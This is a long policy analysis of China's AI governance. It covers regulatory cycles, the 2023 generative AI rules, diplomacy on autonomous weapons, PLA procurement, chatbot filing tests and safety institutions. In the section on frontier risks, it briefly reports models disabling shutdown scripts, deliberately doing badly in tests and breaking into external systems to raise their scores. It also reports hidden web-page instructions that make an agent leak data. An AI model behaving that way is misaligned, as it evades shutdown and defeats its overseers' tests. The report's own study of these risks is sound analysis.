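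Defenders of the argument can reply that a government may hide an accident from the public and still learn from it. In 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Workers buried part of a wrecked carriage at the site, but within weeks the government had cut train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines. The case supports the reply, but the crash was impossible to hide and caused a public outcry. A fault in an intelligence service's software might be known only to people whose careers would end if they reported it.

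Leaders who know of a danger may still tolerate it. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an article on the 2023 AI rules with a phrase common in Party circles, which the Carnegie Endowment translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Officials who believe this will accept a good deal of risk to avoid falling behind the United States.

The argument therefore supports a narrower forecast than its defenders want. The Party has a strong reason to forbid systems that its own officers can't switch off, but almost no reason to forbid reliable systems that track dissidents. It will also tend to learn about faults late, so it is more likely to set limits after an accident than in time to prevent one.

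### The swings since 2017

Singer and Sheehan, in their Carnegie Endowment history of AI policy, describe a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind or growth weakens.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic indicators | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5%; China's share of global funding for AI startups rises from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | Heavy investment, few rules |
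| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, perhaps ahead | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak economy; startup funding down by almost half | Mixed |

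Singer and Sheehan write that confidence in Chinese technology and economic growth moved together until 2025 and have now diverged, which makes policy harder to predict. Their own figures suggest that the two diverged earlier. Growth was healthy from 2017 to 2019, when policy was loose. The crackdown started in 2020, the worst year for growth in decades, although the economy was already recovering when regulators stopped the payments company Ant's share sale that November. Confidence is consistent with policy in all three completed periods, while growth is clearly consistent with it only in the third. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to confidence, which points towards tighter control since DeepSeek.

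Three completed periods are a small sample, however, and analysts infer the leaders' confidence partly from the policies it is supposed to explain. Rules also take a long time to write, so the leaders' confidence may have changed by the time a rule takes effect. The deepfake regulation took effect in January 2023, when the leaders were already alarmed by ChatGPT.

Over the cycle, the state loosens and tightens its control of companies and information, but neither the loosening nor the tightening made it limit itself. Police surveillance grew quickly during the Go-Go years, when policy was at its loosest, and did not shrink during the crackdown.

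### How the 2023 rules changed between draft and final text

The rules for generative AI are the best case for studying a swing in regulation, because the CAC published a strict draft on 11 April 2023 and a softer final version followed in July. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final text is in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

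| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other agencies |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Bad output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain it, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' real identity | Providers must check it | No such duty |
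| Profiling of users | Restricted | Restriction dropped |
| AI that an organisation does not offer to the public | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required |

No developer could have guaranteed that all its training data was true. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and large companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had released a limited version of its own chatbot a month before the draft. Youth unemployment peaked in June, between the draft and the final version. Sun and Zeng note in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC was less prominent in the final version. The NDRC, which is responsible for growth, had joined the signatories.

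This fits the cycle, but the CAC wrote its strict draft five months after ChatGPT appeared, when China already felt behind and the economy was weak. The rules became less strict when other agencies joined the drafting. The leaders' mood seems to affect policy partly by influencing which agencies help write it, so a forecaster should check who signs a draft as well as its contents. A more ordinary explanation is that regulators everywhere tend to soften a draft after hearing from the companies it affects.

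The concessions mostly benefited companies. Providers no longer had to check users' identities (Cooley, *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), but the state lost little because China's Cybersecurity Law already required real names for many online services. The changes also removed limits on profiling users but left the Party's content rules in place.

The exemption for organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public matters most for limits on the state. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* treats it as a clarification for these organisations, and its purpose was to help innovation. But because the rules cover only public services, they also leave out a model that a police bureau uses internally, so the change left the security agencies as free as before.

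The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in May 2023, and lawyers took this as a sign of more rules to come, as in Morrison Foerster's *Interim Measures Governing Generative AI Issued, AI Law on the Way* (2023). More than three years later, China still has not passed the law, which is a reason for caution when basing forecasts on legislative plans.

### What the cycle predicts for 2026–2028

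In mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan expected that a stronger economy would bring more control. The economy has since been steady but not strong. It grew 4.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in the third, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Growth remains within the official target of about 4.5–5%, but investment in fixed assets fell 7.2% in the first nine months, according to Li's *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* (2026). High-tech manufacturing, by contrast, grew 14.3%. Technology is still strong and the economy still weak, so by Singer and Sheehan's account, policy should be mixed.

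Policy has been mixed. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. In July 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026), an article in the newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The draft export list of October and the limits on researchers' travel and on foreign investment also move toward tighter control. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that people will soon be unable to download China's most powerful models freely.

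The state has pushed for rapid adoption of AI at home. The AI Plus programme aims to have the newest AI devices and software agents in use across more than 70% of key areas of the economy and government by 2027. In January 2026 eight ministries backed vouchers that help companies pay for computing power. Regulators registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, which implies about 446 registrations that year. Companies still need permission, but it is evidently getting easier to obtain.

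Beijing is tightening its control over what leaves the country while letting AI spread more freely at home. Control and growth are increasing together, so a cycle between the two doesn't describe this well. American chip controls better explain the tightening on exports, because they give Beijing a reason to guard its own technology and something to bargain with.

The next two years should help to show whether the cycle or rivalry with the United States is the better explanation. If the chip shortage holds back Chinese models and the leaders feel behind again, the cycle predicts lighter rules for companies by 2027 or 2028, and probably a weaker AI law or none. It also predicts fewer restrictions on exporting models, because companies that are behind need foreign users. If Beijing tightens those restrictions even as its models fall behind, rivalry is the better explanation. If Chinese chips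 improve faster than expected and growth recovers, both explanations predict more control over companies, so seeing more control would do little to distinguish them.

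## Human control over weapons: declared limits and military practice

China's diplomats have written about human control of weapons in far more detail than its leaders have about human control of AI in general. The diplomats' statements are specific enough to check whether they would prohibit a particular weapon, and in most cases they would not.

### The five conditions

Much of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Government experts meet in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of activist groups, listed China among 26 states that supported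 a ban. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list.

According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of lethal autonomous weapons, so armies could still develop and stockpile them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

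A position paper that China had issued a few days earlier made the offer smaller still, because it defined the weapons by five conditions:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of executing a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once somebody has started the weapon, nobody can stop it.
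4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

Lawfare called this characterisation very narrow and pointed out that the paper did not support a binding agreement, although China had supported one in 2016. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes China as still endorsing one, which fits the delegation's speech better than the paper Lawfare discussed.

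China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the conditions and proposes a treaty against weapons that meet all five. Such a treaty would not cover the Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s. The Harpy circles over an area, searches for enemy radar and dives into whatever radar it finds, with no operator choosing the target. The treaty would also not cover a hypothetical attack drone that hunts for tanks by itself but has a radio link through which an officer can call it off.

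| Condition | Harpy | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Met after launch | Met, unless the officer steps in |
| Impossibility of termination | Probably met | Not met |
| Indiscriminate effect | Not met, because it attacks only radars | Not met, because it attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | Not met | Not met, if its software is fixed |

The proposed treaty would ban neither. A manufacturer whose weapon met all five conditions could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or freezing the weapon's software before launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since it could kill the soldiers who launched it and nobody could call it back. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would barely restrict the PLA.

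China considers an autonomous weapon "acceptable" only if people can suspend it at any time and its use respects the legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. A Harpy that nobody can recall doesn't meet this definition, but the proposed ban doesn't cover it either. China's paper doesn't mention weapons that fall between the two categories. It calls for regulating acceptable weapons but would let each country choose its own measures. China sees no humanitarian concern in autonomous drones that only gather intelligence, even though a human might attack a target that the drone's software picked out.

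There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. China argues that general bans could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the same technology, and a narrow ban that the major powers would sign might achieve more than a broad one they would ignore. The United States has not accepted a treaty of either kind, so on paper China has offered slightly more. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which also permits a great deal.

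China's later papers use broader language but don't add a test. China Daily reported that in December 2021 China urged all countries to keep their weapon systems under human control. China (2025) wrote that military AI should be "people centered", comply with humanitarian law and minimize collateral casualties.

### Summits, votes and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty there. China could support a ban in that forum knowing that Russia or the United States would probably stop it. Its choices in other forums are therefore better evidence of its position. The main ones are the UN General Assembly and REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

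| Date | Text | China's choice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the first REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution asking for a report on autonomous weapons, adopted by 152 votes to 4 | Abstained |
| September 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, with about 60 endorsements | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Statement with President Biden on nuclear weapons | Agreed |
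| Late 2025 | Further UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña, signed by 35 of 85 countries present | Did not sign |

China joined the vaguest of the REAIM texts and stayed out of the two more detailed ones, although none was binding. Chinese diplomats say they prefer the UN to meetings that a few countries organise. China has also abstained at the UN itself, which its diplomats' preference for the Geneva forum would explain. The United States also refused the A Coruña declaration and voted against the 2025 resolution, so China's refusals are weak evidence of anything specific to China.

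The exception is the nuclear statement of 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and American officials had spent months urging China and Russia to match it.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. It does not mention the software that warns of an attack, identifies what is coming and recommends a response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles on the way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, partly because the system reported so few missiles. An officer who received the same alarm from software that had already combined every source of data might have had nothing to check it against, even though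 humans would still have decided whether to launch.

No treaty backs the statement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have made no formal commitments to renounce them. Its outlook for the next step is more optimistic than most. It argues that armies adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years instead of months. It adds that much of the testing is commercial and partly public, so negotiators could refer to those testing standards without exposing secret programmes.

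On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had an obvious opportunity to repeat the commitment. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) records that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. Russia might have objected to including it, or the drafters might have kept to familiar phrases. The dialogue has no date, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

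### What Bessent reported in November 2026

Trump and Xi also met separately that day. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who reported their agreement on military AI, described it in different ways in an interview quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term). He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. On this point, the Chinese readout includes only Xi's general sentence on human control.

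The wording of these limits would matter a good deal in a war over Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese drone loses its radio link near the coast and attacks a truck its software has identified as a missile launcher. Suppose also that an AI system at headquarters could order the opening missile strike by itself.

| Wording | Drone attacks the truck | System orders the opening strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: "any military decisions" | Forbidden, if read literally | Forbidden |
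| Bessent: "major military actions" | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Xinhua: AI under human control | Unclear | Forbidden on any natural reading |

All three wordings forbid the second case, which no government plans to allow, but they differ on the first, which armies are preparing for. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who launches a hundred drones in the morning is involved in what they attack that afternoon.

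As of early December, neither government has published a text of the agreement. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, named an official to carry out the agreement or proposed a way to check compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An unpublished text may exist, since Bessent spoke of what "it says", as though he had a document in mind, and AsiaOne mentions unspecified "other safeguards".

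Bessent may well have reported the conversation correctly. Taken at face value, Xi's general principle covers weapons, and a listener could easily have heard agreement in it. But a treasury secretary has no authority over the American armed forces, and Bessent had reason to present the trip as a success. China published its 2024 nuclear commitment in its own words but has not done the same here, so this commitment is considerably weaker evidence of Chinese policy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put something in writing.

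### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA's doctrine gives AI a large role in war. Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into three stages. In mechanised warfare, armies fight with engines and armour. In "informatised" warfare, they connect their forces through sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*, 智能化战争), AI helps at every step from finding a target to attacking it. China's 2019 defence white paper described this third stage as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi called at the Party Congress for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

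In outline, satellites, drones and radars collect data, and software combines it into one picture of the battlefield. Other software predicts what the enemy will do and proposes plans. A commander picks one, and unmanned systems carry out much of it. The aim is to complete this cycle faster than the enemy, so that the enemy is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

The doctrine keeps a commander in the process but pressures that commander to decide quickly. Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* quotes the Chinese officer Chen Hanghui on the possibility that human minds would no longer keep up with machine-driven combat. In that situation, a human who checks each decision slows the whole force, so a side trying to win will want the human to check less.

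Another reason for the PLA to rely on software is that its leaders doubt their officers' abilities. Since about 2015, military newspapers have criticized the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have learned these skills in combat. A system that recommends plans could help weak commanders, but they are also the least likely to notice when a plan is bad.

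### What the PLA buys

Doctrine describes the military that Chinese strategists want, while procurement notices are the best public evidence of what the PLA is trying to build. In these notices, military units ask for equipment or announce who will supply it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has done the largest studies of them.

| CSET study | Notices | Period | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
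| *Harnessed Lightning*, 2021 | 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 records | April to November 2020 | 273, mostly private technology companies |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 2025 | 2,857 AI-related contract awards | January 2023 to December 2024 | 1,560, of which 338 won at least two contracts |
| *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026 | Thousands of requests for proposals | 2023 and 2024 | Not applicable, since these are requests |

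In the first study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy found that about a third of the contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, especially drones. Others were for intelligence analysis, predicting equipment failures, and electronic warfare. Only a small share was for command and control. From these contracts they estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. AI contracts made up about half a per cent of the records, but this may be an undercount, because a unit that buys a truck with an AI navigation system may not mention AI.

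In the second study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found that state-owned defence groups and their research institutes still headed the list of suppliers. But nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won more than one contract were companies without declared state ownership or a long history in defence, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. This breakdown leaves out the more than 1,200 organisations that won a single contract, so it covers only a minority of suppliers.

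The two studies' counts average about 43 AI contracts a month in 2020 and 119 a month in 2023–24. Some of this apparent growth may come from the method, because the researchers searched different sources in different ways. The 2026 study covers PLA requests in fields including command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It shows that the PLA's interest has spread well beyond vehicles to software that advises commanders.

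Commercial language models make military AI cheaper to develop. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an open-weight model from the American company Meta into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not recall the model. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the PLA had a strong Chinese model to use. A PLA hospital announced that it was using R1 to help doctors plan treatment. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a self-driving support vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters later found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's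 Qwen.

These cases show that a limit on military AI would have to cover models that any unit can download for free, and would be much harder to enforce than a limit on a few special weapons. None of them shows a language model choosing whom to kill. The hospital's use is ordinary, and Norinco was trying to sell a product.

Procurement notices probably understate work on nuclear command and advanced weapons, because the PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases. A tender shows what a unit wanted, but not whether the supplier delivered it, the system worked or anybody used it. Suppliers and officers also label ordinary software "intelligent" because the word attracts money.

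Procurement notices show even less about human control. A notice for a drone swarm rarely says whether an officer must approve each attack or what the drones do when they lose contact. Those details are in software settings and rules of engagement, which armies keep secret. If the PLA cancelled a weapon because nobody could reliably stop it, the only public sign might be that no second tender appeared. The notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants autonomy, but they can't show how much it has refused.

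### Officers who distrust the machines

Some Chinese military authors are less enthusiastic about AI than the doctrine is. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, examined 64 Chinese-language journal articles from 2016 to 2022, many by officers and defence researchers. The writers worried that the PLA had too little good data and lacked proper ways to test AI before using it, and that enemies could deceive its sensors or break into its networks. Some doubted that commanders would trust systems that cannot explain their advice.

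In July 2025 an article in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots would cause indiscriminate killing and accidental deaths. It called for research on the law and ethics of using them, but did not call for the army to stop developing them. Because the article was written for Chinese military readers, its warning is better evidence of real concern than a paper written for diplomats in Geneva.

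Most of these worries are about performance. An officer who fears that a swarm will attack friendly troops wants a more reliable swarm. Better testing would make the weapon safer, but it would also give commanders more confidence to let it act alone. Worry about losing command, by contrast, is a reason to keep an officer in the process even if the software works well. Both kinds of worry appear in Chinese military writing, but the worry about performance is easier to find.

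### Nuclear missiles and drones

Human control is more believable for some weapons than for others. Xi has strong selfish reasons to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands. He evidently does not trust all his military leaders: in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. A leader in that position wants every launch order to come from him and has little reason to share the decision with generals or software. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it means to fire only in retaliation, it gains little from a machine that could launch a few minutes sooner, because some of its missiles are hidden on mobile launchers and submarines.

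China's nuclear forces are changing in a way that weakens this argument. The US Defense Department reports that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's warheads land. Leaders would then have minutes to decide, relying on data from sensors and software. A human would still give the order, but whether that person would have time to doubt the warning, as Petrov did, depends on how the PLA builds the system, which the 2024 statement doesn't cover. So the promise is credible for the launch decision itself, mainly because Xi doesn't have to give up anything he wants to keep it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that he would accept limits on weapons the PLA wants.

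Drones are the clearest example of a weapon that China wants to act alone. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both have fitted some drones with software that follows a target after the link fails. Jamming around Taiwan would probably be at least as heavy, and a drone that had to wait for permission would be useless once it lost its link.

Using many drones at once also favors leaving more decisions to software. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a system that it said let one soldier direct more than 200 drones. If that soldier took ten seconds to check each target, checking 200 would take more than half an hour. In practice the soldier will approve a type of target or an area and leave the rest to the software. China could describe that arrangement as human control. Under its 2022 paper, the drones would be acceptable as long as somebody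 could suspend them at any time, which nobody could do if their communications were jammed.

The PLA is a centralised army whose political officers share command with military ones, and it may well be slower than the American forces to give machines decisions that it refuses to give lieutenants. But a lieutenant can be disloyal or start a crisis by making a political judgement. These risks matter less for a drone that hunts for radars, which has no loyalties and whose mistakes usually cause only local losses. Central command could therefore make the PLA stricter about machines that advise generals and more relaxed about drones that strike trucks.

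Human control is hardest to forecast for systems that fall between missiles and single drones, such as planning software that recommends which bases to strike first. A general will formally approve the software's recommendations, which satisfies every promise China has made about human control. The best measure of that control would be how often generals reject the recommendations, but the PLA has no reason to publish this figure.

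## What domestic rules, testing bodies and company commitments show

China's civilian regulators publish far more about how they control AI than the PLA does. They have set the number of test questions and the pass marks for public chatbots, so outsiders can see fairly precisely what a company does and does not have to prove before launching one.

### How a chatbot gets permission

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own model. Under the 2023 Interim Measures it has to go through filing (bei'an, 备案), which usually works like this:

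1. The company tests its model and training data against the state's safety standard and writes up the results.
2. It sends them to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, the instructions it gave its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials in the province check the papers and question the model themselves through a test account.
4. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again.
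5. The CAC gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

Filing here is more like a licence than a notification, because a company can't launch until it has a filing number. A company that builds its service on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the province.

A company whose model fails testing usually tries again. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear, and that the whole process took months. Companies that break the rules after launch risk a warning or a suspension. In 2024 officials in a district of Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

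The standards committee TC260 set the pass marks in its February 2024 text:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
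| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A national standard took effect in November 2025. China's first national standards on AI security still addressed current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: eight concern the core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, seven concern individual rights such as privacy, and two concern accuracy. Only three of the eight socialist-values risks are political in a narrow sense: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the country's image. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many governments restrict.

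The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each socialist-values or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other listed risk. In the smallest permitted bank, at least 400 of the 2,000 questions, or 20%, must therefore cover socialist values. Only one listed risk, endangering people's physical or mental health, is directly about bodily harm, and its minimum is 20 questions, or 1%. The list doesn't include loss of control, so there is no minimum for it.

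These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses the other 870. A careful company could use those 870 to ask about pathogens and explosives. But a company that wants its filing number quickly will prepare for what officials ask in step 3, and the Financial Times reported that many of those questions were about political sensitivities and Xi. The bank of questions to refuse has to cover even less, only socialist values and discrimination.

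All of these tests examine what a model writes. Evaluators usually test for loss of control by giving a model tools and a task to see whether it will disobey its operators, and none of these tests does that.

Newer binding rules also deal mostly with harm to users. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft had required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures". Regulators dropped the requirement for direct human control, probably because companies would have struggled to provide it for so many users.

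### Where frontier risks come in

Officials have dealt with frontier risks mainly through guidance. TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed a year later. The table lists both versions alongside the binding rules.

| Text | Legal force | Enforcement | Does it limit the state's own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
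| Filing under the 2023 measures | Binding | No launch without a number; warnings and suspensions | No, it covers only services to the public |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Directive to officials | Superiors can discipline officials | No, it tells them to prepare for accidents |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | None directly | No |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Law | Nothing specific to enforce | No |
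| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Voluntary test | Certificates and published results | Only if an agency volunteers |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Depends on standards still to come | In part, through state universities and institutes |
| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Binding | As for other public AI services | No |
| Standards on AI agents, 2026 | Mostly drafts and proposals | None yet | No |

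In Framework 2.0, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer describe. According to SESEC, the committee introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's intelligence, purpose and how widely people use it. Ten days after releasing the framework, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for this grading.

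TC260's warnings are stronger in Framework 3.0. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke into real external systems to raise their scores. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. But TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and the chapter that covers models deceiving their testers also lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent anquan risks.

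The CAC guided the drafting of Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies.

Some of this guidance will probably become binding. TC260 released its first framework in September 2024 and a plan for standards four months later, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. Labels also help censors trace rumours, which gave the CAC a second reason to want them. Requirements to test for loss of control may well take longer, because such tests cost companies money and don't help with censorship.

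Emergency planning looks more like the systems Xi called for in April 2025. In February 2025, the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, which now mentions AI anquan alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In September 2025, TC260 added a guide to classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents, from which officials can learn whom to call when an AI system fails. The guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, so officials who follow it may still not know how to stop a system that resists.

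The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has gone further towards actual tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to older tests of content and security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. According to ChinAI (2026), companies can register to have their models tested, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. CAICT has usually left out the companies' names, so a bad result does little damage to a company's reputation.

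CAICT has also been slow to run the new tests. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the benchmark. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A model that passes the filing tests could fail in the same way, because those tests don't involve carrying out tasks.

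Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT itself, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Another state-led benchmark was under way in July 2026. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

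Officials reacted faster to AI agents because millions of people had suddenly heard of one, but they issued warnings to users rather than orders to developers. OpenClaw, an agent that can carry out tasks on its user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were risky. In March the national cyber emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's mascot.

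TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. By September the government was turning its principles into rules that would leave decisions with the user, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). China's first working standard for keeping an AI system under control will probably be for agents.

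### Testing bodies without the power to stop a release

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. The body that appeared in February 2025, CnAISDA, mainly represented China abroad, although many observers had expected an institute that would test models. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and its telephone number belonged to Tsinghua University, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* and the longer Carnegie paper behind it. The Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), found that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

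CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could be catastrophic for humanity. Someone has to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but CnAISDA wasn't set up to do that.

By 2026 some of CnAISDA's leaders had more influence within China. On 20 March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice-chairs. Both are leaders of CnAISDA. Zhou's appointment fits the prediction by Singer and colleagues that the association would matter mostly by raising its members' standing. At the working group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

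CnAISDA was still a network in mid-2026. Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society after the World AI Conference in July, argues that looking for a single Chinese safety institute may have been a mistake. He says the Shanghai laboratory builds tests while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The Shanghai laboratory trains its own large models, so its engineers know first-hand how such models work.

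That experience also gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, since it may have to judge its competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand another company's model before release or that its test results automatically affect regulatory approval. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation, but China already requires companies to submit public chatbots for approval. The CAC could add a test for loss of control to that procedure without waiting for a new law, so the absence of such a test is more telling than it would be in a country with no approval procedure.

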